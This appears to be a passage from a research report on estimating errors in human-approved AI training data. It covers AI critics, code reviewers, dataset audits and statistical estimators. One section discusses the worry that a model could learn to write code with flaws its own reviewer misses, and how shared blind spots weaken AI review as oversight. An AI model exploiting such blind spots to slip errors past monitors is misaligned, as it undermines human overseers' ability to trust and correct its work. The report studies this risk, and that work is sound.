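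The critiques didn't help significantly. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs either. The researchers suspect this was because the critics used less computing power than ChatGPT, which had many attempts at each problem while the critic had one attempt at each critique. They used an early critic without the search step and didn't test whether more computing power would have helped, so the result is weak evidence about the critics of 2026. Still, errors that remain in approved data after a long selection process may take more work to find than a single quick critique.

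Trębacz and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in December 2025 for ordinary code changes. They tested a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, with different amounts of computation on issues that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code base and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, the newer reviewer caught a large share of the severe issues. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. A reviewer can usually find a mistake with a few targeted checks, without the broad search that writing a correct change may require.

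Recall was consistently higher on code that people had written, and it fell faster on model-written code when the researchers reduced the computation. This matters for training data because a model has usually written the answers, and a company might want to run a critic with little computation on millions of them. The researchers acknowledge that the test set contains only issues people had already identified. An earlier model had found all of them first, so they are probably easier for a similar model to find than issues nobody has found. If the newer reviewer found an unknown bug, the test couldn't count it.

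The patches in the Django study show how much a reviewer's effort can matter when the errors have already passed one filter. These are the shares of the 55 wrong patches that each model rejected:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% |

Opus caught more errors at higher effort without more false alarms, wrongly rejecting only 2 of the 35 correct patches at every level. But no setting caught much more than half of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues warn that the stricter tests may demand too much. Without the 32 patches whose issue may not require the tested behaviour, Opus at high effort rejected 15 of the remaining 23, or 65%. Two of the three researchers have an interest in the subject because they work for a company whose software uses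 this kind of review, although the result is unfavourable to AI reviewers.

### When the critic and the author are the same model

A critic may miss the errors of a model it closely resembles. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, and OpenAI's newer code reviewer and its code generator are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to write code with flaws that its own reviews don't catch. They can't measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's results on code from Codex and from people. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on people's work, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective.

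The faster fall in recall on model-written code is consistent with shared blind spots, but model-written bugs may also be harder for any reviewer to find. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to run a different company's model on the same code and see whether its recall falls in the same way.

A model can miss an error when writing and still catch it when reviewing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs they had written, each with a formally proven security hole. When asked to look for vulnerabilities, the models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. The test was generous because the question told them what kind of error to look for, and because every program was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

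Before they give an answer, newer models may already catch many of the errors a reviewer would find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 Codex improved its programs by reviewing its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained little. According to the paper, Opus probably gained little because it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading the code. If so, a critic built from the same model has little chance of finding the errors left in its finished answers, because the model's own checks already missed them.

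A second model finds some different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewed them in a fresh session. Of the errors that at least one model found, 41% were found by both. The overlap between two separate Claude sessions was 52%, so much of the difference between reviewers is variation from one attempt to the next.

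One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Song, the only author, couldn't verify some of the records for the Claude reviews. More importantly, the errors were planted rather than made by Claude, so the experiment can't show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

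Models of different sizes from one company also tend to miss the same errors. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They both missed 21 of the same patches, when about 13 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. Some patches were evidently hard for both, either because the defects were subtle or because the models had similar training.

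Shen and colleagues also found a sign that shared memory of the training data can mislead a critic. They asked Opus to write the official fix for each issue from memory, without seeing any code. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose official fix it could reproduce completely, and 31% for issues whose fix it could reproduce only in part. The researchers suggest that it may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers, without checking the patch against the issue. The two groups of issues may also differ in difficulty, and the researchers ran this test only on Opus.

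## What have similar audits of human-approved data found?

Audits of other human-approved data have found many errors, but few show what share of all the approved items was wrong. Two reviewers read every item in parts of two logic datasets and judged about 42% incorrect. Most other audits checked only items that a model or a score had flagged, and confirmed errors in 5% to 80% of those. These shares depend on how the audit picked the items as well as on the quality of the data, so none can be used as an estimate of the error rate in answers rated flawless.

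The usual model for such audits is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowd workers check them. Averaged across the test sets, the workers found that 51% of the suspicious labels were wrong, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. OpenAI followed the same two steps in its 2024 audit of answers rated flawless, but most likely published only the percentage of suspicious answers that were confirmed to be wrong.

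### Olympiad proofs with full marks

The closest match to a chat answer rated flawless is a long, model-written proof that an expert gave full marks. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to check the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, which answer problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders had scored each solution out of 7, and the researchers counted only those with all 7 points as correct.

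In their method, pessimistic verification, a model checks each proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. The simplest version repeats a check of the whole proof. The version that worked best checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round in which the model finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. The later rounds make the model look closely at individual steps, and stopping early saves computation on proofs with obvious mistakes.

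Majority voting would defeat the purpose of repeated readings. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle error each time it reads a proof, and the readings are independent. At least three of five readings will detect the error only 16% of the time, but at least one will detect it 83% of the time. Flagging a proof after a single detection also increases false alarms. If the model wrongly flags a sound proof in 5% of readings, at least one of five readings will flag it 23% of the time. In a set of 1,000 proofs with 100 faulty ones, going from one reading to five would raise the number of faulty proofs caught from 30 to 83 and the number of sound proofs flagged from 45 to about 204.

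In the experiments, majority voting made almost no difference. With up to seven checks per proof instead of one, the recall of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from about 66% to 82%, but the share of full-mark proofs it rejected also rose, from 8% to 15%.

That second increase is a drawback only if the proofs deserved full marks. To find out, Huang and colleagues read some of the objections to full-mark proofs themselves. They called an objection critical if the error undermined the whole proof or left a gap that was hard to fill, minor if the error was a typo or easy to fix, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood something.

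| Model that objected | Objections read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The researchers conclude that most objections from GPT-5-mini and the stronger models identified critical errors. This is true of the three models combined (27 of 50), but not of GPT-5 alone (9 of 20). The models had been told to accept proofs with only minor issues, so GPT-5 did not follow its instructions in nearly half of its objections. Most objections from Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, were unfounded. Audits of the same proofs could therefore report that 80% or 5% of objections identified critical errors, depending on the critic.

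GPT-5 rejected one full-mark proof that was supposed to find every function satisfying an equation. The proof finds five, but in two of its cases it only looks for a solution of a particular form, so it never rules out others. In another example, GPT-5 objected to a sign error that cancelled out later and left the conclusion intact. The researchers suggest that this proof deserved 5 or 6 points instead of 7, which makes it "incorrect" under their rule, although a less strict reader might call the error minor. Readers can't check this example because the proof printed with it doesn't contain the coefficient that GPT-5 criticised.

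These counts can't show how many full-mark proofs are faulty. The denominator is the number of objections the researchers read, not the number of full-mark proofs, and the description of the case study omits how they chose the 10 or 20 objections per model. The counts also can't be added, because several models may have objected to the same proof.

If GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of full-mark proofs, and the 20 objections were a random sample of those rejections, then the 10 that found critical errors suggest that about 7.5% of full-mark proofs contain a critical error the model noticed. But 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of objections from 27% to 73%, which gives a range of 4% to 11% of proofs. The estimate excludes errors that GPT-5-mini missed, and it relies on the judgment of researchers who had developed the method they were testing.

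Huang and colleagues also take the results as support for using GPT-5 to label proofs in their own new dataset. The support is partial because the case study covers only proofs that GPT-5 rejected, so it can't be used to estimate how many faulty proofs GPT-5 accepts.

### Human preference data

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a team at Google used a score instead of a critic to decide which human judgements to check. The training set of HH-RLHF contains 160,800 pairs of answers, and in each pair a person chose the better one. The score works as follows:

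1. For each record, the program finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts.
2. It measures how probable a language model considers the person's choice, first without any help and then after reading one of the similar records as an example. It does this for all 15.
3. It averages the 15 changes in probability and compares the result with the results of the neighbouring records.
4. It flags the records with the most extreme values in either direction. A choice that becomes much less probable contradicts its neighbours, and one that becomes much more probable usually looked very implausible to begin with.

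The team flagged 8,500 records, or 5.3%. They paired each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either person's choice was objectively wrong. Gemini gave verdicts on 8,485 pairs and judged at least one choice wrong in 3,516 of them, or 41%. No person checked these verdicts.

The 41% is a share of pairs, and the wrong choice is sometimes in the neighbour, which the score may not have flagged. Gemini found the wrong choice in the flagged record itself in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for 1,490 random records. The score therefore finds errors at about twice the rate of random selection. But in a separate test with 350 random records, Gemini found a wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, so much of the 41% comes from the pairing and the judge, not the score.

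If 14.9% of all the records were wrong, the training set would contain about 24,000 errors. The audit identified 3,873 of them, or about one in six. Both numbers depend on how strict the judging model is. Gemini found errors in 38.4% of 448 flagged pairs from the HH-RLHF test data, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick found them in 35.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs.

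Some of the errors are hard to dispute. In one test conversation, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The human rater preferred an answer that suggests trying to drive first over one that recommends a bus or an Uber.

The team also audited the top-rated answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated single answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The score flagged 344 of the 8,433 answers rated 4. For each flagged answer, the team looked for a similar answer to a similar prompt with a rating below 2, which produced 70 pairs. Gemini judged 18 of these pairs (25.7%) to be real contradictions, compared with 4 (5.7%) of 70 random pairs from the unflagged answers. In one contradiction, an answer that listed apparently invented studies on road-reporting systems got a 4, while a similar answer with invented statistics got a 1.

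These two percentages are close to OpenAI's 24% and 6% only by coincidence. The 25.7% is a share of pairs, each of which required a similar answer with a bad rating. A contradiction can also mean that the low rating was unfair and the 4 was deserved, so some of the 18 contradictions may not involve a faulty top-rated answer. Even if all 18 did, they would be only 0.2% of the 8,433, because the search was so narrow.

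### Does a better model prove that the flags were right?

A company can also test flags indirectly, without human rechecking, by removing or reversing the flagged ratings, training a model on the result and checking whether the model improves. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained the same model on each cleaned dataset and on the original, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

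The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models. It flagged a pair when more than half of them preferred the answer that the original rating had rejected. These are the average scores that a different reward model gave to the trained models' answers:

| Dataset | Original data | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged ratings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
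| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped in all four datasets, so those pairs were probably harmful. If the committee had been right about which answer was better, reversing the ratings should have helped too, but it made the model worse in three of the four.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to see why they were flagged. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so ranking them is not much use for training. Some of the flagged ratings were correct. An improvement after removing the flagged pairs therefore shows that they were bad training material, but not necessarily that the raters chose wrongly.

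Cleaning can also improve a model without examining any ratings. One of the 13 methods keeps the 6,000 or so prompts with the most topic tags and ignores which answer people preferred. It raised the score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.72. The main comparison doesn't include removing pairs at random, so it doesn't show how much of each gain comes from the flags. Part of the committee's advantage may come from preferences that reward models share, since another reward model did the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't measure recall or false positives, because nobody knows which ratings are wrong.

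The Google team tried the same test on HH-RLHF and got smaller gains. The trained model agreed with the human choices in the test data 68.45% of the time after training on the original data, and 68.96% after training on data in which the team had reversed or removed the choices that Gemini judged wrong. Training on the repaired data with an earlier version of the software gave only 68.55%. Deleting almost all the flagged pairs without consulting Gemini gave 68.79%, even though Gemini had found nothing wrong with more than half of them. These differences are too small to show much about whether Gemini's verdicts were right.

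### Logic formulas that people had checked

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, took the opposite approach and had people inspect every item first. Both datasets pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language that a computer can reason with. The sentence "every dog barks", for example, becomes

$$\forall x\,(\text{Dog}(x) \rightarrow \text{Barks}(x))$$

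which means that anything that is a dog barks. Replacing the arrow with "and" would be a serious mistake, because the formula would then mean that everything in the world is a barking dog.

MALLS resembles approved chat data because GPT-4 wrote its formulas, and the dataset's creators described 1,000 of them as human-checked. Two reviewers trained in logic checked the first 100 of these and all 275 items in one part of FOLIO. Each reviewed half the items, then cross-checked the other's half. They initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of the 100 MALLS items.

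These percentages are shares of all the items inspected, so they estimate prevalence directly, but they depend on what counts as one item. In FOLIO, 73 of the 275 items are whole stories of about six sentences, and a single wrong sentence makes the story wrong. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, about 47% of six-sentence stories would contain at least one. The researchers also corrected 17 labels that stated whether a conclusion follows from its story. They report this as 8.4% of the dataset, but it is 8.4% of the 202 conclusions and 6.2% of all 275 items.

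After the human review, Brunello and colleagues tested whether a model could have found the errors. Google's Gemma 4 judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. It called about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas incorrect. It judged about half of the items in each dataset correct, and more than 97% of those judgments were right. At most about 4 of the 117 FOLIO errors were therefore among the items it approved, which implies a recall of roughly 97% if "uncertain" counts as a flag.

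That is far above the 25% to 71% that the best critics achieved on planted errors and known bugs. Checking a short formula against a sentence, with a list of what each symbol means, is probably easier than checking a research paper or a code change. The errors were also cruder, and 29 of the 117 FOLIO formulas weren't well-formed. The researchers also chose the best model and prompts using the same data they report results on.

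The researchers estimate that a reviewer who starts with the items Gemma flags could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy after reading 20% of it, while a reviewer reading in random order would have to read 76%. Flagging alone can't achieve this, because 57.5% of the items were correct at the start and fixing another 20% gives at most 77.5%. The rest of the improvement comes from Gemma, which also rewrote the formulas it didn't approve. As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on 213 formulas they already knew to be correct, and the rewriting damaged no more than 5% of them.

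### When the errors agree with each other

A 2026 audit of RVL-CDIP, a large collection of scanned documents labelled by type, argues that automatic detection fails when errors are frequent and systematic. The argument is convincing for any detector that learns what is normal from the labels. If ten similar questions have the same wrong answer and raters approve it twice, those two ratings contradict the other eight, so a detector can find them. If raters approve it nine times, the one correct rating looks like the mistake.

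The HH-RLHF score can miss frequent errors because it looks for choices that contradict their neighbours. FOLIO also had frequent errors, but Gemma found them by comparing each formula with the meaning of its sentence instead of with other formulas. Similarly, a critic that judges each answer on its own can find an error that every rater missed, unless its training has led it to miss the same error.

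### Tasks that models kept failing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that software developers screened for quality. Each task comes with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of these tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed. If 10% of the 362 unaudited tasks were also flawed, the total would be about 24%. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 would almost certainly give too high a number, because OpenAI selected tasks in which something was likely to be wrong. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so tasks with such tests tend to end up among the 138.

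A test that accepts wrong solutions has the opposite effect. Models appear to succeed, so the task stays out of the audit. The wrong Django patches that Shen and colleagues studied had passed a benchmark's tests. Auditing only the tasks that models fail can therefore find one type of flaw efficiently but miss almost all tests that accept wrong solutions.

### The audits side by side

| Audit | What people had approved | What picked the items to check | Who confirmed the errors | What the percentage is a share of |
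|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Labels in ten test sets | An algorithm | Crowd workers | 51%: suspicious labels; at least 3.3%: all labels |
| Huang and colleagues | Olympiad proofs with 7 out of 7 points | Four language models | The researchers | 5% to 80% critical: objections that the researchers read |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, HH-RLHF | Choices between two answers | A score based on similar records | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41%: pairs of a flagged record and its neighbour |
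| *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, HelpSteer2 | Answers rated 4 out of 4 | A similar score, plus a search for badly rated matches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.7%: pairs of a top-rated and a badly rated answer |
| Brunello and colleagues | Logic formulas in FOLIO and MALLS | Nothing: reviewers read every item | Two reviewers | 42.5% and 42%: all items inspected |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks and their tests | Frequent failure by models | OpenAI | At least 59.4%: the 138 often-failed tasks |

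## How can an audit estimate the errors that critics miss?

The most dependable method is to have careful reviewers check a random sample of the answers the critic didn't flag, along with a sample of those it did. A company can also correct the critic's flag rate for its known mistakes, combine the flags with a small set of human labels, or compare what two critics find. These alternatives can reduce the amount of reviewing, but with a weak critic they save almost none and can give estimates that are far off. All these methods depend on people judging a set of answers correctly, so no estimate includes errors that even the best reviewers miss.

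The examples below continue the invented audit, in which 10% of answers are faulty and the critic has 50% recall and a 30% false-flag rate. Suppose the company now has 100,000 answers in the same proportions, so the critic flags 32,000 and passes 68,000.

### Reviewing unflagged answers

Reviewers draw a random sample from each group and examine every sampled answer from scratch, without a tight time limit. They find errors in 15.6% of the flagged answers and 7.35% of the unflagged ones. The prevalence is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group:

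$$\hat p = f\,e_1 + (1-f)\,e_0 = 0.32 \times 0.156 + 0.68 \times 0.0735 = 0.10$$

Here $f$ is the flag rate, $e_1$ is the error rate among flagged answers and $e_0$ is the error rate among unflagged ones. The formula assumes that both samples are random and the reviewers are right, but it assumes nothing about the critic. A critic that flagged answers at random would still give a valid estimate, though a less precise one.

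The same reviews also measure the critic's recall on the errors that raters missed, which planted errors can't do reliably. The flagged group contributes 5 of the 10 percentage points, so the recall is 50%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an identity that connects recall to the errors left behind. If a company reviews a share $b$ of its answers and the review reaches a share $s$ of all errors, the error rate among the rest is

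$$p\,\frac{1-s}{1-b}$$

With $p$ = 10%, $s$ = 50% and $b$ = 32%, this gives the expected 7.35%. Gulati and Wunder point out that once the prevalence and the share reviewed are fixed, recall and the remaining error rate determine each other, so a company that reports improvements in both has shown only one improvement.

The precision of the estimate depends on how the company divides its reviews. If it reviews $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ unflagged answers, the standard error is

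$$\sqrt{\frac{f^2 e_1(1-e_1)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-f)^2 e_0(1-e_0)}{n_0}}$$

The best split samples each group in proportion to its size times $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, where $e$ is the group's error rate, so larger groups and those with error rates closer to 50% get more reviews. With 800 reviews, that means 317 flagged and 483 unflagged answers, and the standard error is 1.04 percentage points. Reviewing 800 answers at random gives 1.06 points. The weak critic hardly helps, because its flagged answers aren't much more likely to be faulty than unflagged ones.

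A critic with 80% recall and a 5% false-flag rate would do much better. It would flag 12.5% of the answers, and 64% of the flagged answers would contain errors, compared with 2.3% of the rest. With 800 reviews, the standard error would fall to 0.67 points. A plain random sample would need about 1,980 reviews to match that.

Measuring the error rate takes reviews away from finding errors to fix. If the company with the weak critic used all 800 reviews on flagged answers, it would find about 125 errors, compared with about 85 under the best split. But many companies will want to review every flagged answer anyway. The only sampling error then comes from the unflagged group, and 500 extra reviews there would give a standard error of 0.79 points. Those reviews would also put the critic's recall at roughly 43% to 59%, which is useful for such a small addition to an audit with 32,000 reviews.

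A sample of unflagged answers gives little information about very rare errors. If reviewers check 300 unflagged answers and find no errors, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Among 68,000 answers, a 1% rate would mean 680 errors.

Showing reviewers critiques only for flagged answers can also bias the estimate. Suppose the critiques help them find 90% of the errors in flagged answers, while they find only 60% of those in unflagged answers. The estimated error rate drops from 10% to 7.5% (4.5 points from the flagged group and 3 from the unflagged one), and the critic's recall appears to be 60% instead of 50%. The company can avoid most of this bias by giving reviewers the same help with both groups, for example by running a second, oversensitive critic on every sampled answer.

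### Weighting a sample that favours risky answers

The weights matter whenever an audit checks a larger share of some groups than of others. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) studied English translations of Buddhist scriptures written in Pali. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, producing 46,479 translations. A risk score ranked them by how unusual the Pali was, how far each translation was from the other two, and how far it was from the source. Metzger checked all of the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five larger groups.

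| Group by risk score | Translations | Checked | Share with an error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 49.6% | 248 |
| Rest of the riskiest fifth | 8,796 | 500 | 16.8% | 1,478 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 12.4% | 1,153 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 10.6% | 985 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 9.4% | 874 |
| Lowest-risk fifth | 9,295 | 500 | 10.0% | 930 |

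Of the 3,000 checked translations, 18.1% had an error. This overstates the overall error rate because the riskiest 500 make up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of all translations. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimate of 12.2%, plus or minus 1.2 points.

An audit that stopped at the riskiest 500 items would have found 248 of about 5,670 errors. The lowest-risk fifth of the data contains almost four times as many, although its error rate is only a fifth as high. The margin of 1.2 points is no better than a simple random sample of 3,000 would give, partly because Metzger used a sixth of the checks on the riskiest 1% of the data. That was reasonable for testing whether the risk score works, but an audit meant mainly to estimate prevalence should divide its reviews differently.

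In this study, three language models compared each translation with the Pali and an existing human translation, then labelled it by majority vote. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations. The panel had caught 97.4% of the errors that Metzger found, but Metzger agreed with only 64.5% of the errors that it reported. If those rates held everywhere, the true figure would be about 8% instead of 12.2%. They probably don't, since Metzger deliberately filled the 500 with difficult and disputed cases. Still, the uncertainty about the labels is several percentage points, more than the sampling error that the margin describes.

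### Correcting the flag rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which an earlier section applied to the people checking flags, also works on the critic itself. Solving the flag-rate equation for the prevalence, with recall $s$ and false-flag rate $a$, gives

$$\hat p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

In the example, this is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 10%. A company that already knows $s$ and $a$ can run the critic on new answers and estimate the prevalence of errors without further human review. The correction works even if prevalence differs in the new answers, provided the critic's recall and false-flag rate stay the same.

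The trouble is that 30 of the 32 points in the flag rate would be there even if the data had no errors. The estimate depends on the remaining 2 points, and small mistakes in $s$ or $a$ change it enormously:

| Recall used | False-flag rate used | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 32% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% |

If the false-flag rate used is above 32%, the estimate becomes negative. If $s$ equals $a$, the formula divides by zero.

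Suppose the company measures both rates by reviewing 800 random answers, of which about 80 are faulty and 720 sound. When the critic has read many more answers than that, the standard error of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-a}\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,a(1-a) + p\,s(1-s)}{800}}$$

For the weak critic, the standard error is 8.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 16 points either way on a true value of 10%. Counting the errors in the same 800 answers would have given a standard error of 1.06 points. The correction therefore makes little sense when the company has just reviewed a random sample of the data it is auditing. It is mainly useful when the measurements of $s$ and $a$ come from somewhere else.

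But recall measured on other data may not apply to the data being audited. Audits usually take $s$ from planted errors, which can make it too low or too high. McAleese and colleagues wanted planted bugs that a critic sometimes missed, so that critic's recall on them is low by design. Using a recall of 40% instead of 50% would double the estimated prevalence. A critic trained on planted errors may find them more easily than real ones, and using a recall of 70% instead of 50% would halve the estimate.

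*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how much a judge's recall and false-flag rate can vary even when the questions stay the same. In the paper, Mistral Large judged answers that two small models had written to the same biology questions. The gap between its recall and its false-flag rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.18. A company that measured its critic on last year's assistant and borrowed those rates to audit this year's could therefore get a biased estimate. The paper shows that this bias is inversely proportional to the gap. In one of its comparisons, borrowed rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

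The correction can't give a useful estimate when the critic flags nothing. In the chatbot study by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic gate's recall was 22% in one batch, where it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, and about 18% over several batches. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, it flagged nothing. With $f = 0$, the formula gives zero if the gate never raises false alarms, because zero divided by the recall is still zero, and a negative number if it does.

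If the gate had failed 10% of conversations, the formula would give a true rate of faulty conversations between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact recall and on whether the false-flag rate was 0% or 5%. Zhang and colleagues offer this range only as an illustration. Nobody had measured the gate's false-flag rate, and their recall figure counts recurring problems, but the formula needs the share of faulty conversations that the gate fails.

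### Adding a human correction to the critic's average

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also starts from the flag rate, but it doesn't need separate values for recall and false flags. Reviewers check a random sample, and the company measures how far the critic's average differs from theirs:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = f + (y - g)$$

Here $y$ is the share of reviewed answers that people judged faulty, $g$ is the share of those answers that the critic flagged, and $f$ is the share of unreviewed answers that the critic flagged. In the example, the estimate is 32% + (10% − 32%), or 10%.

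The reviewers had already found errors in 10% of the sample, but the critic can show whether that sample was unusual. Suppose that by chance the critic flagged 35% of the reviewed answers instead of 32%. Flagged answers are faulty more often, so the reviewers would on average find errors in about 10.25% of the sample. PPI gives 32% + (10.25% − 35%), or 7.25%, which is a large overcorrection. It subtracts a full error for each extra flag in the sample, although replacing an unflagged answer with a flagged one raises the expected number of errors by only about 0.08 (15.6% minus 7.35%).

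A refined version, PPI++, scales the correction by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}} = y + \lambda\,(f - g)$$

The company chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the estimate's variance. For the weak critic, the best value is about 0.08, and the estimate in the unlucky sample is 10.25% + 0.08 × (32% − 35%), or 10.0%. If the critic's flags are useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the plain human average.

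Chen and colleagues derive the variance of each estimator. Applying their formulas to the 100,000 answers, with 800 reviews, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Method | Weak critic (50% recall, 30% false flags) | Strong critic (80% recall, 5% false flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, critic ignored | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Flagged and unflagged samples, best split | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.2 | 1.15 |
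| PPI | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| PPI++ | 1.05 | 0.78 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen when both use the same labels, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be in this setting. Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately is still more precise with the strong critic, because it uses the flags to decide which answers people review, while PPI++ uses a random sample.

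They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They kept 10% of the human votes, used a model judge for the rest, and calculated 90% intervals for the share of votes that one model won. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they ruled out little. The PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

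The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to use the human votes alone. Each test had only 41 to 49 votes, which by the usual formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges added little to this, unsurprisingly, since they were often close to guessing. But a company with a poor critic could take PPI++'s threefold advantage over Rogan–Gladen as a reason to use it, when counting the company's human labels would work about as well.

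How the two families compare depends on where the human labels come from. PPI needs labels from a random sample of the data being audited, so it can't save work by reusing an old calibration set, but it avoids the bias that reuse can cause. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that PPI++ also degrades more gradually as the critic gets worse, though it advises treating every estimate with more caution when the critic is poor.

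A third approach accepts a little bias to get a more stable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates prevalence, recall and the false-flag rate together, choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely. It restricts recall and the false-flag rate to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. If the critic flagged 40 of 80 faulty answers, for example, recall would have to lie between about 44% and 56%. This restriction stops the estimate from drifting to implausible values when there are few labels, but it causes bias if a true rate lies outside its interval, which can happen fairly often with 75% intervals. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with alternatives that treat all answers alike. A version that fits separate rates for answers on which the critic was more or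 less confident did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, so the method seems most useful for small audits.

### Counting what two critics both find

An audit can use two critics to estimate the total number of errors without anyone reviewing unflagged answers. It runs both critics on the same data, has people check the flags, and counts the confirmed errors found by each critic and by both. If critic A found 60 errors, critic B found 50, and 30 of those were the same, then A caught 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A also caught 60% of all errors, there are 100 in total.

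Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this argument to George Pólya, who applied it in 1975 to two proofreaders reading the same text:

$$\hat e = \frac{a_1 a_2}{c}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the numbers of errors the two readers found, and $c$ is the number they both found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark.

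The two critics in the example found 80 different errors between them, and the formula implies that both missed another 20, for a total of 100. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 8, so the 95% range for the total is roughly 84 to 116. Klazar proves a guarantee of the estimate's accuracy, but it is very cautious. For critics with recalls of 60% and 50%, it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth in 95% of cases only when there are at least about 25,600 errors.

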